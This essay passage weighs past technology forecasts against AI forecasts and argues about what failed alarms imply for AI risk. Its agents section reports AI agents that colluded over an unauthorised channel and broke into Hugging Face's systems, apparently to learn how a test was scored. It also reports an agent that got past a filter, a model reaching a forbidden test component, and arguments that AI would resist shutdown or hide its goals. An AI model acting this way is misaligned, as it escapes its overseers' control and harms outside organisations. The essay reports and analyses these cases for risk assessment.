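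Supersonic travel is a clear example of people overestimating long-run change. In the 1960s, American aviation officials predicted a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. British Airways and Air France flew fourteen Concordes from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since. The aircraft worked, but it burned a lot of fuel, and governments restricted supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

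Luu describes how Alvin Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), invited readers to extend what looked like a convincing trend in top speeds: 100 miles per hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 4,000 soon afterwards. But airliners in 2026 cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Toffler also expected people to colonise the ocean floor long before 2000.

### Misjudging exponential growth

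Psychologists have found one reason people might underestimate long-run change. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value after five more years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who adds the latest yearly increase, 93, for each further year gets 613.

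In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help, and people with daily experience of growing quantities did no better.

Later researchers found the same bias outside the laboratory. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2009 that the more American households underestimated compound interest, the more they tended to borrow and the less they tended to save. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought of the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for social distancing. Exponential growth bias therefore tends to make people worry too little about a growing danger.

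Underestimating growth can't explain the first half of Amara's law, because people who make that mistake should expect too little in the short run as well. Some other error, such as overlooking the practical obstacles to using a new technology, must explain the early excitement.

The experiments also tell participants, or let them assume, that growth will continue, but in practice it usually slows. A person who extended Toffler's speeds in a straight line would have been closer to the truth than someone who calculated the exponential correctly. Luu blames many of the futurists' failures on the opposite mistake of assuming that exponential growth would continue and spread to everything. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year.

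A forecaster can predict a growth rate correctly and still misjudge what people will do with the result. Luu notes that Dixon was roughly right about the falling cost of telephone lines, but wrongly concluded that households would install many of them.

### The verdict on Amara's law

The first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects, is better supported than the second, that they underestimate its long-run effects. Factory owners, software firms and airlines met obstacles that enthusiasts had overlooked, and such obstacles delay useful technologies as well as useless ones. But many forecasts were still too high after twenty or thirty years, and no study here found that forecasts regularly shift from too high to too low as the horizon lengthens.

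The second half of Amara's law may still be true for technology as a whole, even if it is false for the typical technology. Suppose investors expect ten new technologies to be worth 10 units each in thirty years, or 100 in total. Eight turn out to be worthless, and the other two are worth 80 each. The investors overestimated eight of the ten technologies but underestimated the total by 60 units. Scorers who count every prediction equally can't detect this, and nobody seems to have collected the data needed to do so.

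The clearest underestimates in the cases studied here are of indirect consequences, such as the car's effect on where people live. Forecasters can extend a trend in speed or cost, but they have no comparable data to extend when predicting how people will rearrange their towns and workplaces in response.

Amara's law often describes the history of successful technologies well. It is much less useful for judging a new technology, because applying it requires assuming that the technology will succeed.

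## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

Many forecasts about AI are easier to check than older alarms because the forecasters gave dates and probabilities. Checking them requires separating capability, or what AI systems can do, from harm, because a system may be able to help with a crime that nobody commits, and a fairly weak system can hurt many people if it is widely used.

### Underestimated test scores

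In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records on political and economic questions. They estimated how well AI would do on several *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the results that AI systems had achieved by mid-2025:

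| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so they count as fewer than four separate surprises. But the participants overestimated progress in another technology, expecting machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. A simple rule that extended existing trends did better than the typical participant across the 38 questions resolved so far.

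The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had found the same error earlier. In 2021, forecasters he commissioned expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach about 13 per cent by June 2022. It reached 50.3 per cent, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places in the far tail of their predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

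Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expected a top score of 14 per cent in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. OpenAI soon released a model that scored 33 per cent, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The previous leading models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, which makes the jump look smaller.

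The panel also forecast the length of the longest programming tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In spring 2026 the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

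Mathematics produced a larger surprise. In May 2026 a small betting market on Manifold gave a 4 per cent chance that any AI would score 90 per cent or more by the end of the year on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The comparison isn't quite fair to the bettors, because in May errors in the benchmark could still cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In June its owners corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

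Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from an earlier contest. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who expected AI to advance quickly did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were as follows:

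| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

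Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half. They were too optimistic about software repairs, but flaws in the test may explain that. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59 per cent of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that hadn't memorised the expected answers would have struggled to score above 84 per cent.

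*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was bolder. In it, AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Its publisher, a small research group called the AI Futures Project, graded the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 per cent of the expected speed. At that rate, a change that takes 13 months in the scenario would take 20 in reality. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, but its market value reached $500 billion four months late, and AI sped up research less than expected.

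The group raised its estimate to 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the change may come from a different list of predictions, since the update left out the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. The group also admitted two clear misses, as the survey it had chosen showed no rise in public concern about AI, and China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. The group graded its own work and chose the weighting, so the exact percentage means little. But events have moved somewhat more slowly than the scenario predicted, and its most dramatic predictions are for 2027 and later.

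In 2020, forecasters on the site Metaculus thought that general AI, defined to include skill with robots, was about 50 years away. By February 2026 their median date was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, though it had moved two years later in the previous twelve months. Other medians recorded during 2026 include October 2032 and, on Metaculus' list of questions, November 2030. The forecast for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, has also moved later. In December 2024 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. Medians recorded in 2026 were between September 2027 and August 2028, so the expected date has moved back by almost as much time as has passed.

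Expert forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, whereas Amara's law says that people expect too much in the short run. But the law is about a technology's effects, not its test scores. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24 per cent of their time, but they took 19 per cent longer with them. A later METR study found a speed-up of 4 to 20 per cent, which METR thought was probably too low. So early users overestimated the immediate benefit of AI in their own work, while forecasters underestimated both its test scores and the money it would earn.

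### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. Two recent graduates built a similar model that August. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

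No wave of harm followed the release, so withholding the model had probably prevented very little. Dropping the precaution showed whether the alarm was justified, as relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA had. But the warning was quite accurate about the form of harm, since later and much better models do write spam, fraudulent messages and propaganda. In 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its models, though none seemed to have gained a large audience from them. The harm came several years later than the alarm suggested, and its effect on public opinion was still smaller than many people had feared.

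### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

More than sixty countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected *deepfakes*, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, to disrupt them. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information, including the kind made with AI, as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

Researchers who counted cases of AI-made election content found few. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, identified 27 AI-made items that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a database of cases from around the world. Half had no deceptive purpose; some candidates, for instance, had used AI to translate their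 own speeches. Most of the deceptive ones were of a kind that people could have made cheaply without AI.

Some deepfakes were serious attempts to interfere. Before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Counts of public cases also leave out private messages and don't show whether people have stopped believing genuine recordings. Still, the alarm greatly overestimated the effect of deepfakes in 2024. Voters already had plenty of false information, and AI made it cheaper to produce without making it more believable.

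### Help for novices in biology

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that in two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026 without any publicly known attack of this kind. But his forecast was about whether more people could carry out such attacks, which is harder to check than whether anyone has.

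Written tests suggest that he had reason to worry. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts had not expected AI to match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but it did so in early 2025. They thought such abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Respondents to the 2025 survey of 421 people gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of this danger to "high" that year, and it did.

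The best evidence about physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks related to work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

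So few participants succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It does not show whether they helped people with some training, and it did not test the stronger models of 2026. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons.

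### Young workers

Fears that machines will replace workers have returned with AI, and some forecasts now give dates. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists a decade later, and Hinton has said that he spoke too broadly. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

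The closest evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who use the records of a large American payroll company. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their estimate a year earlier was 13 per cent.

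A gap of 19 per cent doesn't mean 19 per cent of these workers lost their jobs. If employment falls from 100 to 90 in exposed jobs and rises from 100 to 111 in others, the gap is 19 per cent, but more than half of it comes from growth in the other jobs. Employers can also produce the gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that about 7 per cent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025 had a year's experience or less, down from 15 per cent in 2023.

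Economists disagree about the cause. Job advertisements for programmers and similar workers began to fall in 2022, when interest rates rose and before many firms used ChatGPT. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers still find the gap when they compare workers within the same firm and when they leave out technology companies. A general slump in the technology industry is therefore an unlikely explanation, though firms may have other reasons to hire fewer beginners in particular occupations.

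Studies of the whole workforce found smaller effects. In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no unusual change in the mix of American occupations since the release of ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2 per cent on pay or hours. Both studies are older than the latest Stanford figures, and broad averages can miss losses in a single trade, like those of the handloom weavers. There is no sign yet of the mass unemployment Amodei forecast, but there is fair evidence of a narrower problem for young people in some occupations. It is still unclear how much of that problem is due to AI.

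### Chatbots and sexual images

While politicians worried about elections, deepfakes were already harming people through pornography. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96 per cent were pornographic, nearly all made without the consent of the women in them. Later tools needed only one photograph, and schoolchildren began using them on classmates. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that the chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. People had identified and counted this harm early, but it attracted far less public concern than the threat to elections, which hardly materialised.

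Forecasters also paid little attention to emotional dependence on chatbots, although the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had warned of it in the 1970s after seeing people confide in a simple program he had written. By 2025 several families had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers. That October OpenAI estimated that each week 0.15 per cent of its 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

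This number doesn't show that chatbots caused the distress, since any group that large includes many suicidal people, and some may have found the conversations helpful. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, OpenAI and MIT found that those who used a chatbot most were the loneliest and most dependent on it, but lonely people may use it more. *AI 2027* did predict that models would flatter their users, though it treated this mainly as a problem for researchers trying to get honest answers.

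### Agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and believed it had isolated them. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

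*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) warned that a system rewarded for a high score might get it in ways its designers never intended. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would try to acquire resources and resist being switched off. In 2024 OpenAI reported a small example, in which a model under test got round a broken exercise by using a part of the test system it was not supposed to reach. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) discussed agents that collude.

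The 2016 paper fits the Hugging Face attack best, because the agents appear to have been pursuing a test score rather than power or survival. None of these warnings gave a date, though *AI 2027* predicted that the leading models of late 2025 would be good hackers. In early 2026, its authors were still unsure how well AI could hack without human help. The known damage was to computer systems and company secrets, far short of the catastrophes that some of the same writers fear. But the kind of harm these warnings described, which many people had considered fanciful, did occur.

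Precautions taken after the attack only partly worked. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, but on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused most work with its most capable models.

### Forecasts of extinction

Very few predictions that AI will end human life have a date that has already passed. The closest example is from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He considered extinction one possible result. The thirty years ended in 2023 without any such intelligence, although he also said he would be surprised if it came after 2030.

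Other forecasts are for the next few years. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI will wipe out humanity by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid his stake in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect it if humanity were extinct. The best-known warning, a single sentence that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in 2023, has no date.

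Most numerical estimates are for 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by then at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Nobody can score either figure yet, and another few years of survival would hardly show which is more accurate. The participants' record on short-run questions doesn't help either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate they had been about events up to 2025 and how likely they thought extinction was.

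## What past alarms imply for AI

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often cite past alarms about technology. Their "argument from failed alarms" is that people feared earlier technologies for no good reason and probably fear AI for no good reason either.

James Lewis calls AI the latest "in a series of panics" in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He says that all the others proved wrong. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, that every new technology that matters has sparked a moral panic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who used to lead research at Meta, has compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee, according to algon33, a blogger who thinks many of the old fears were right.

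Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have raised many alarms about new technologies and other dangers.
2. Those alarms were false or greatly exaggerated.
3. The alarm about AI resembles them in the ways that matter.
4. The alarm about AI is therefore probably false or greatly exaggerated.

Andreessen does not say that history settles the matter. In his essay, reposted in bakingpixel's *a16z* (2023), he concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. Lewis is less careful about the second premise, and one of his own examples counts against it. He mocks a pundit who predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, but the pundit was roughly right. Lewis's figure of 7 million covid-19 deaths includes only those that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people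 than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some estimates for the whole pandemic exceed 20 million.

Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers the only real threat technology has ever posed to human existence. He bases this on the number of warheads, their power and the flight time of missiles, not on the record of past alarms, since no nuclear war has followed any of the warnings about one. If that is the right way to judge nuclear weapons, it is hard to see why a list of failed alarms should settle the question for AI.

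### Cheap alarms and adaptable societies

A more careful sceptic would claim only that most alarms turn out to be false, and could explain why. Anyone can predict a disaster, and frightening stories attract an audience. Suppose people raise 200 alarms about large disasters in a century that has only ten. Even if someone foresaw all ten, 95 per cent of the alarms would be false.

Some people also profit from alarms. LeCun told Axios in 2026 that people shouldn't listen to chief executives who warn of mass job losses, because those executives have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Fortune, 2026). But reassurance is just as easy to offer and can be just as profitable. Andreessen's fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME, and Ethyl paid for forty years of reassuring research on lead. A financial interest on either side is a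 good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. An alarm isn't necessarily true when people act against their own interest either, since the biologists of 1974 halted their own experiments over a danger that was probably small.

The sceptic can add that societies adapt. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a version of this argument from an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He expects AI systems to fail in smaller ways before any failure could cause extinction, and he expects people to learn from those smaller failures. The paper replies that nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so these warnings may come too late to use.

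History partly supports Shah's argument, but people adapted only to harms they noticed and still had time to correct. London improvised hundreds of rest centres within months, while lead in petrol went on harming children for half a century. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of limited failure Shah expected, but the precautions OpenAI took afterwards only partly worked.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are less fair to sceptics in general. They sort doubts about AI risk by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the doubts are mistaken. Writers who collect "panics" make a similar error by assuming that the alarms were mistaken.

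Finally, a sceptic can say that people who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof, because they are asking others to give something up and because precautions can do serious harm, as the German reactor closures show. It is reasonable to ask for some evidence, but how much depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In 1926, officials put the whole burden on the critics of leaded petrol, who could not meet it until the harm had occurred.

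### What one example can prove

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that people who cite past false alarms to dismiss fears about AI never explain what their examples are supposed to prove. One false alarm about coffee shows only that alarms can be false, which nobody denies. He compares the argument to concluding that AI is a fish because a foolish person once denied that halibut are fish.

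He considers whether the coffee example might work as a reminder of many similar cases. If so, it would matter whether too much worry is more common than too little, and he lists tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin as cases of too little. He doubts that anyone has made the comparison properly. The study of 88 alleged false alarms comes closest, but its results fit a very wide range of rates.

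Alexander also points out that it matters how someone found the example. Suppose one person believes that 90 per cent of alarms are false and another believes that 30 per cent are. If they draw one alarm at random and it proves false, that result was three times as likely under the first belief, so it is evidence for that belief. But if a sceptic searches through hundreds of alarms for a false one, he is almost certain to find it under either belief, so finding it doesn't help them decide between the two.

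Alexander finds the same fault on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used Ernest Rutherford's example to warn against calling superintelligence impossible. Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake shows only that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, and experts have also correctly called perpetual motion impossible.

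### Were the old alarms right after all?

Another reply is that the fears on the sceptics' lists were often justified. algon33 argues that coffee houses helped to breed revolutions, machines put textile workers out of work, and books weakened the habit of memorising poems. The coffee example has some historical support. Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close in December 1675 because he thought people plotted and spread slander there, and in July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café two days before the fall of the Bastille. These cases show that rebels met in cafés, but they hardly show that the French monarchy would have survived without them.

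This reply counters the claim that all past alarms were false, but it is much weaker support for fears of AI. If an alarm counts as right whenever some of the predicted harm occurred, almost none will count as wrong. algon33 also concedes that the feared changes did less damage than people expected and that their benefits outweighed it. A sceptic could accept all of this and conclude that AI will bring real losses that people will eventually think worthwhile.

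A third reply is that few of the old alarms were about extinction, and hardly any came from the leading researchers in a field. Nobody seems to have argued seriously that trains or electric light would end the human race. Better comparisons come from physics. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and his colleagues calculated that it could not. Around 2000 some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might create a black hole or a kind of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) notes that these fears led to a detailed technical report. In it, physicists found no danger, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years.

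In both of those cases the experts could calculate the risk and largely agreed, whereas AI researchers have no comparable calculation and disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep neural networks, but Hinton fears that AI could cause human extinction and LeCun dismisses the idea. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad.

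The history of alarms about trains, radio and coffee is very weak evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. It is not a good reason to be calm about that risk, but any reason to fear it has to come from evidence about AI. Alarms about jobs and false information are different because they have close historical parallels.

### Twenty failures in twenty cases

Even if the comparison is fair, a run of failed alarms leaves some chance that the next one is right. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. It starts from the assumption that every possible rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely, and then adjusts for what has happened. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it occurs next time is:

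(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If none of twenty past alarms came true, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the next ten will come true is about 32 per cent.

The answer changes greatly with the reference class:

| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty alarms picked because they failed | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
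| The same twenty and ten that proved right | 30 | 10 | 34% |
| The 88 alleged false alarms, with the 28 that Hansen and Tickner judged real | 88 | 28 | 32% |
| The fears about the atmosphere and the Brookhaven collider | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Years of human existence, counting extinction as the event | 300,000 | 0 | 0.0003% |

The 25 per cent figure is unreliable because, with only two cases, almost all of it comes from Laplace's starting assumption. That assumption still matters with twenty cases, where another common choice would give 2.4 per cent instead of 4.5. The last row has plenty of cases, but in nearly all of those years people had no technology that could have killed everyone.

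Andreessen uses an even wider reference class. He told an interviewer that every era has its hysteria, and his examples included the Salem witch trials and the rise of Nazism (Fortune, 2023). People who feared witches were wrong, but those who raised the alarm about Nazism were right, so this class does not favour the sceptics.

The rule also treats every alarm as an independent trial with a clear result. Counting ozone depletion as a failed alarm because the ozone layer survived would make the next danger look smaller than it is.

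If 4.5 per cent were the right figure, it would be a poor reason to relax. A precaution that costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a disaster costing 1,000 units is worth taking if the disaster is more than 0.2 per cent likely. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough. Alexander calls the extreme cases Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God, and says nobody has a good theory of where they begin. A forecaster who relies on a tiny probability should at least be able to explain where it came from.

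### The anthropic shadow

No list of past alarms can include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this kind of gap in the record makes people underestimate some risks. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly by counting past events, but they could only have evolved on a planet where no such event wiped out their ancestors.

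If an enormous catastrophe struck half of 1,000 planets, and intelligent life later appeared on only a tenth of those but on all of the others, 550 planets would have observers. Only 50 of the 550, or 9 per cent, would have a catastrophe in their past, although the true rate was 50 per cent. The observed rate would be too low by a factor of 5.5, and the error would be larger for deadlier catastrophes. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a similar toy model and defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure it.

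The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record has no such bias. Survival is itself evidence of lower risk, because a species is less likely to last a long time on a dangerous planet than on a safe one. When Eli Rose (2024) posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell gave an example. Suppose the yearly chance that a supervolcano kills everyone is either 50 per cent or 10 per cent, and both are equally plausible. The chance of surviving the first year is then 50 per cent under the higher risk and 90 per cent under the lower one. Survivors should therefore reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent, which is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9).

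When people weigh two hypotheses about the risk of catastrophe and none occurs, they would adjust their estimates just as they would for two hypotheses about rain after a dry first day, even though rain doesn't kill observers. Trammell accepts that people who have never seen a catastrophe are wrong to put the risk at zero. But people who have never seen rain would also be wrong to put its chance at zero. In both cases, the remedy is to start with a sensible estimate and lower it gradually as the event fails to occur.

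Lukas Finnveden objected in the same discussion that adding a second planet changes the answer. Under one disputed way of reasoning about observers, survivors should reduce the probability only to 38.5 per cent. Finnveden agreed that the difference would never be very large. Thomas's argument seems stronger, and if he is right, estimates of nuclear risk from 81 years of peace need no correction for the fact that the people making them survived.

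The dispute matters less for AI than it first appears to. People have survived every year of AI so far, but mostly alongside systems that could not have killed everyone even if they had gone badly wrong. Those years therefore provide little evidence about the danger of human extinction on either view.

### Three views of how AI will change the world

Since counting alarms settles so little, the form of AI's effects becomes more important. Three accounts published in 2025 disagree about it.

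In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which allows for very large effects. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from people's adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades and people to keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

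*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any sudden event. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does people's work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. For instance, a government that raises its money from AI companies has less need to please voters, so it can write rules that favour those companies. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but people may be unable to reverse the result.

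In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict a sudden catastrophe. They argue that engineers train an AI until it behaves well rather than designing its goals, so its goals may differ from the intended ones. In their view, a system much more intelligent than people and with different goals would have reason to hide them until it could win, and would then kill people because they were in its way. They think humanity would get only one attempt, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

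Each view can claim some of the historical cases:

| View | Cases in its favour | Cases against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Electric motors, dial telephones | Leaded petrol, the Hugging Face attack |
| Gradual disempowerment | Handloom weavers, the car | Rising wages after 1840, new jobs for young women after the dial telephone |
| Sudden loss of control | The Tokyo raid of 1945, the simulated ozone collapse, the Hugging Face attack | The knock-out blow, Snow's ten-year deadline, gut bacteria |

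Leaded petrol spread much faster than electric motors had. By the mid-1930s, little more than ten years after it went on sale, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead, because drivers could use it without changing anything. Uses of AI also differ in how much change they require, and so in how fast they can spread. A hospital may take years to reorganise around a diagnostic system, but a software company can add a chatbot to a product that millions of people already use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were able to do so without being widely adopted.

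The car is a good precedent for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because people came to depend on it through many separate decisions that would now be hard to undo. The main evidence against them is that displaced workers or their children usually found other employment, and wages eventually rose. They can answer that this happened because employers still needed human labour, and they expect AI to change that. That is a fair answer, but it means their most important claim is about a situation with no historical precedent.

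Yudkowsky and Soares have the least historical support. Harm can be sudden, as the Tokyo raid and the simulated ozone collapse show, but forecasts of sudden mass death have usually predicted too many deaths or predicted them too soon. Predicting what a superintelligent machine would want is also more like predicting what a government will do than tracing what a chemical does, and forecasters have been worse at predicting governments. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no earlier technology could make plans. If that makes earlier technologies a poor guide to AI, they can set aside the failed forecasts, but they cannot cite the successful ones as support.

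The three views can also be true of different harms. AI could enter hospitals slowly and weaken workers' bargaining power over decades, while a few very capable systems could create a separate danger of sudden loss of control.

### Exponentials and S-curves

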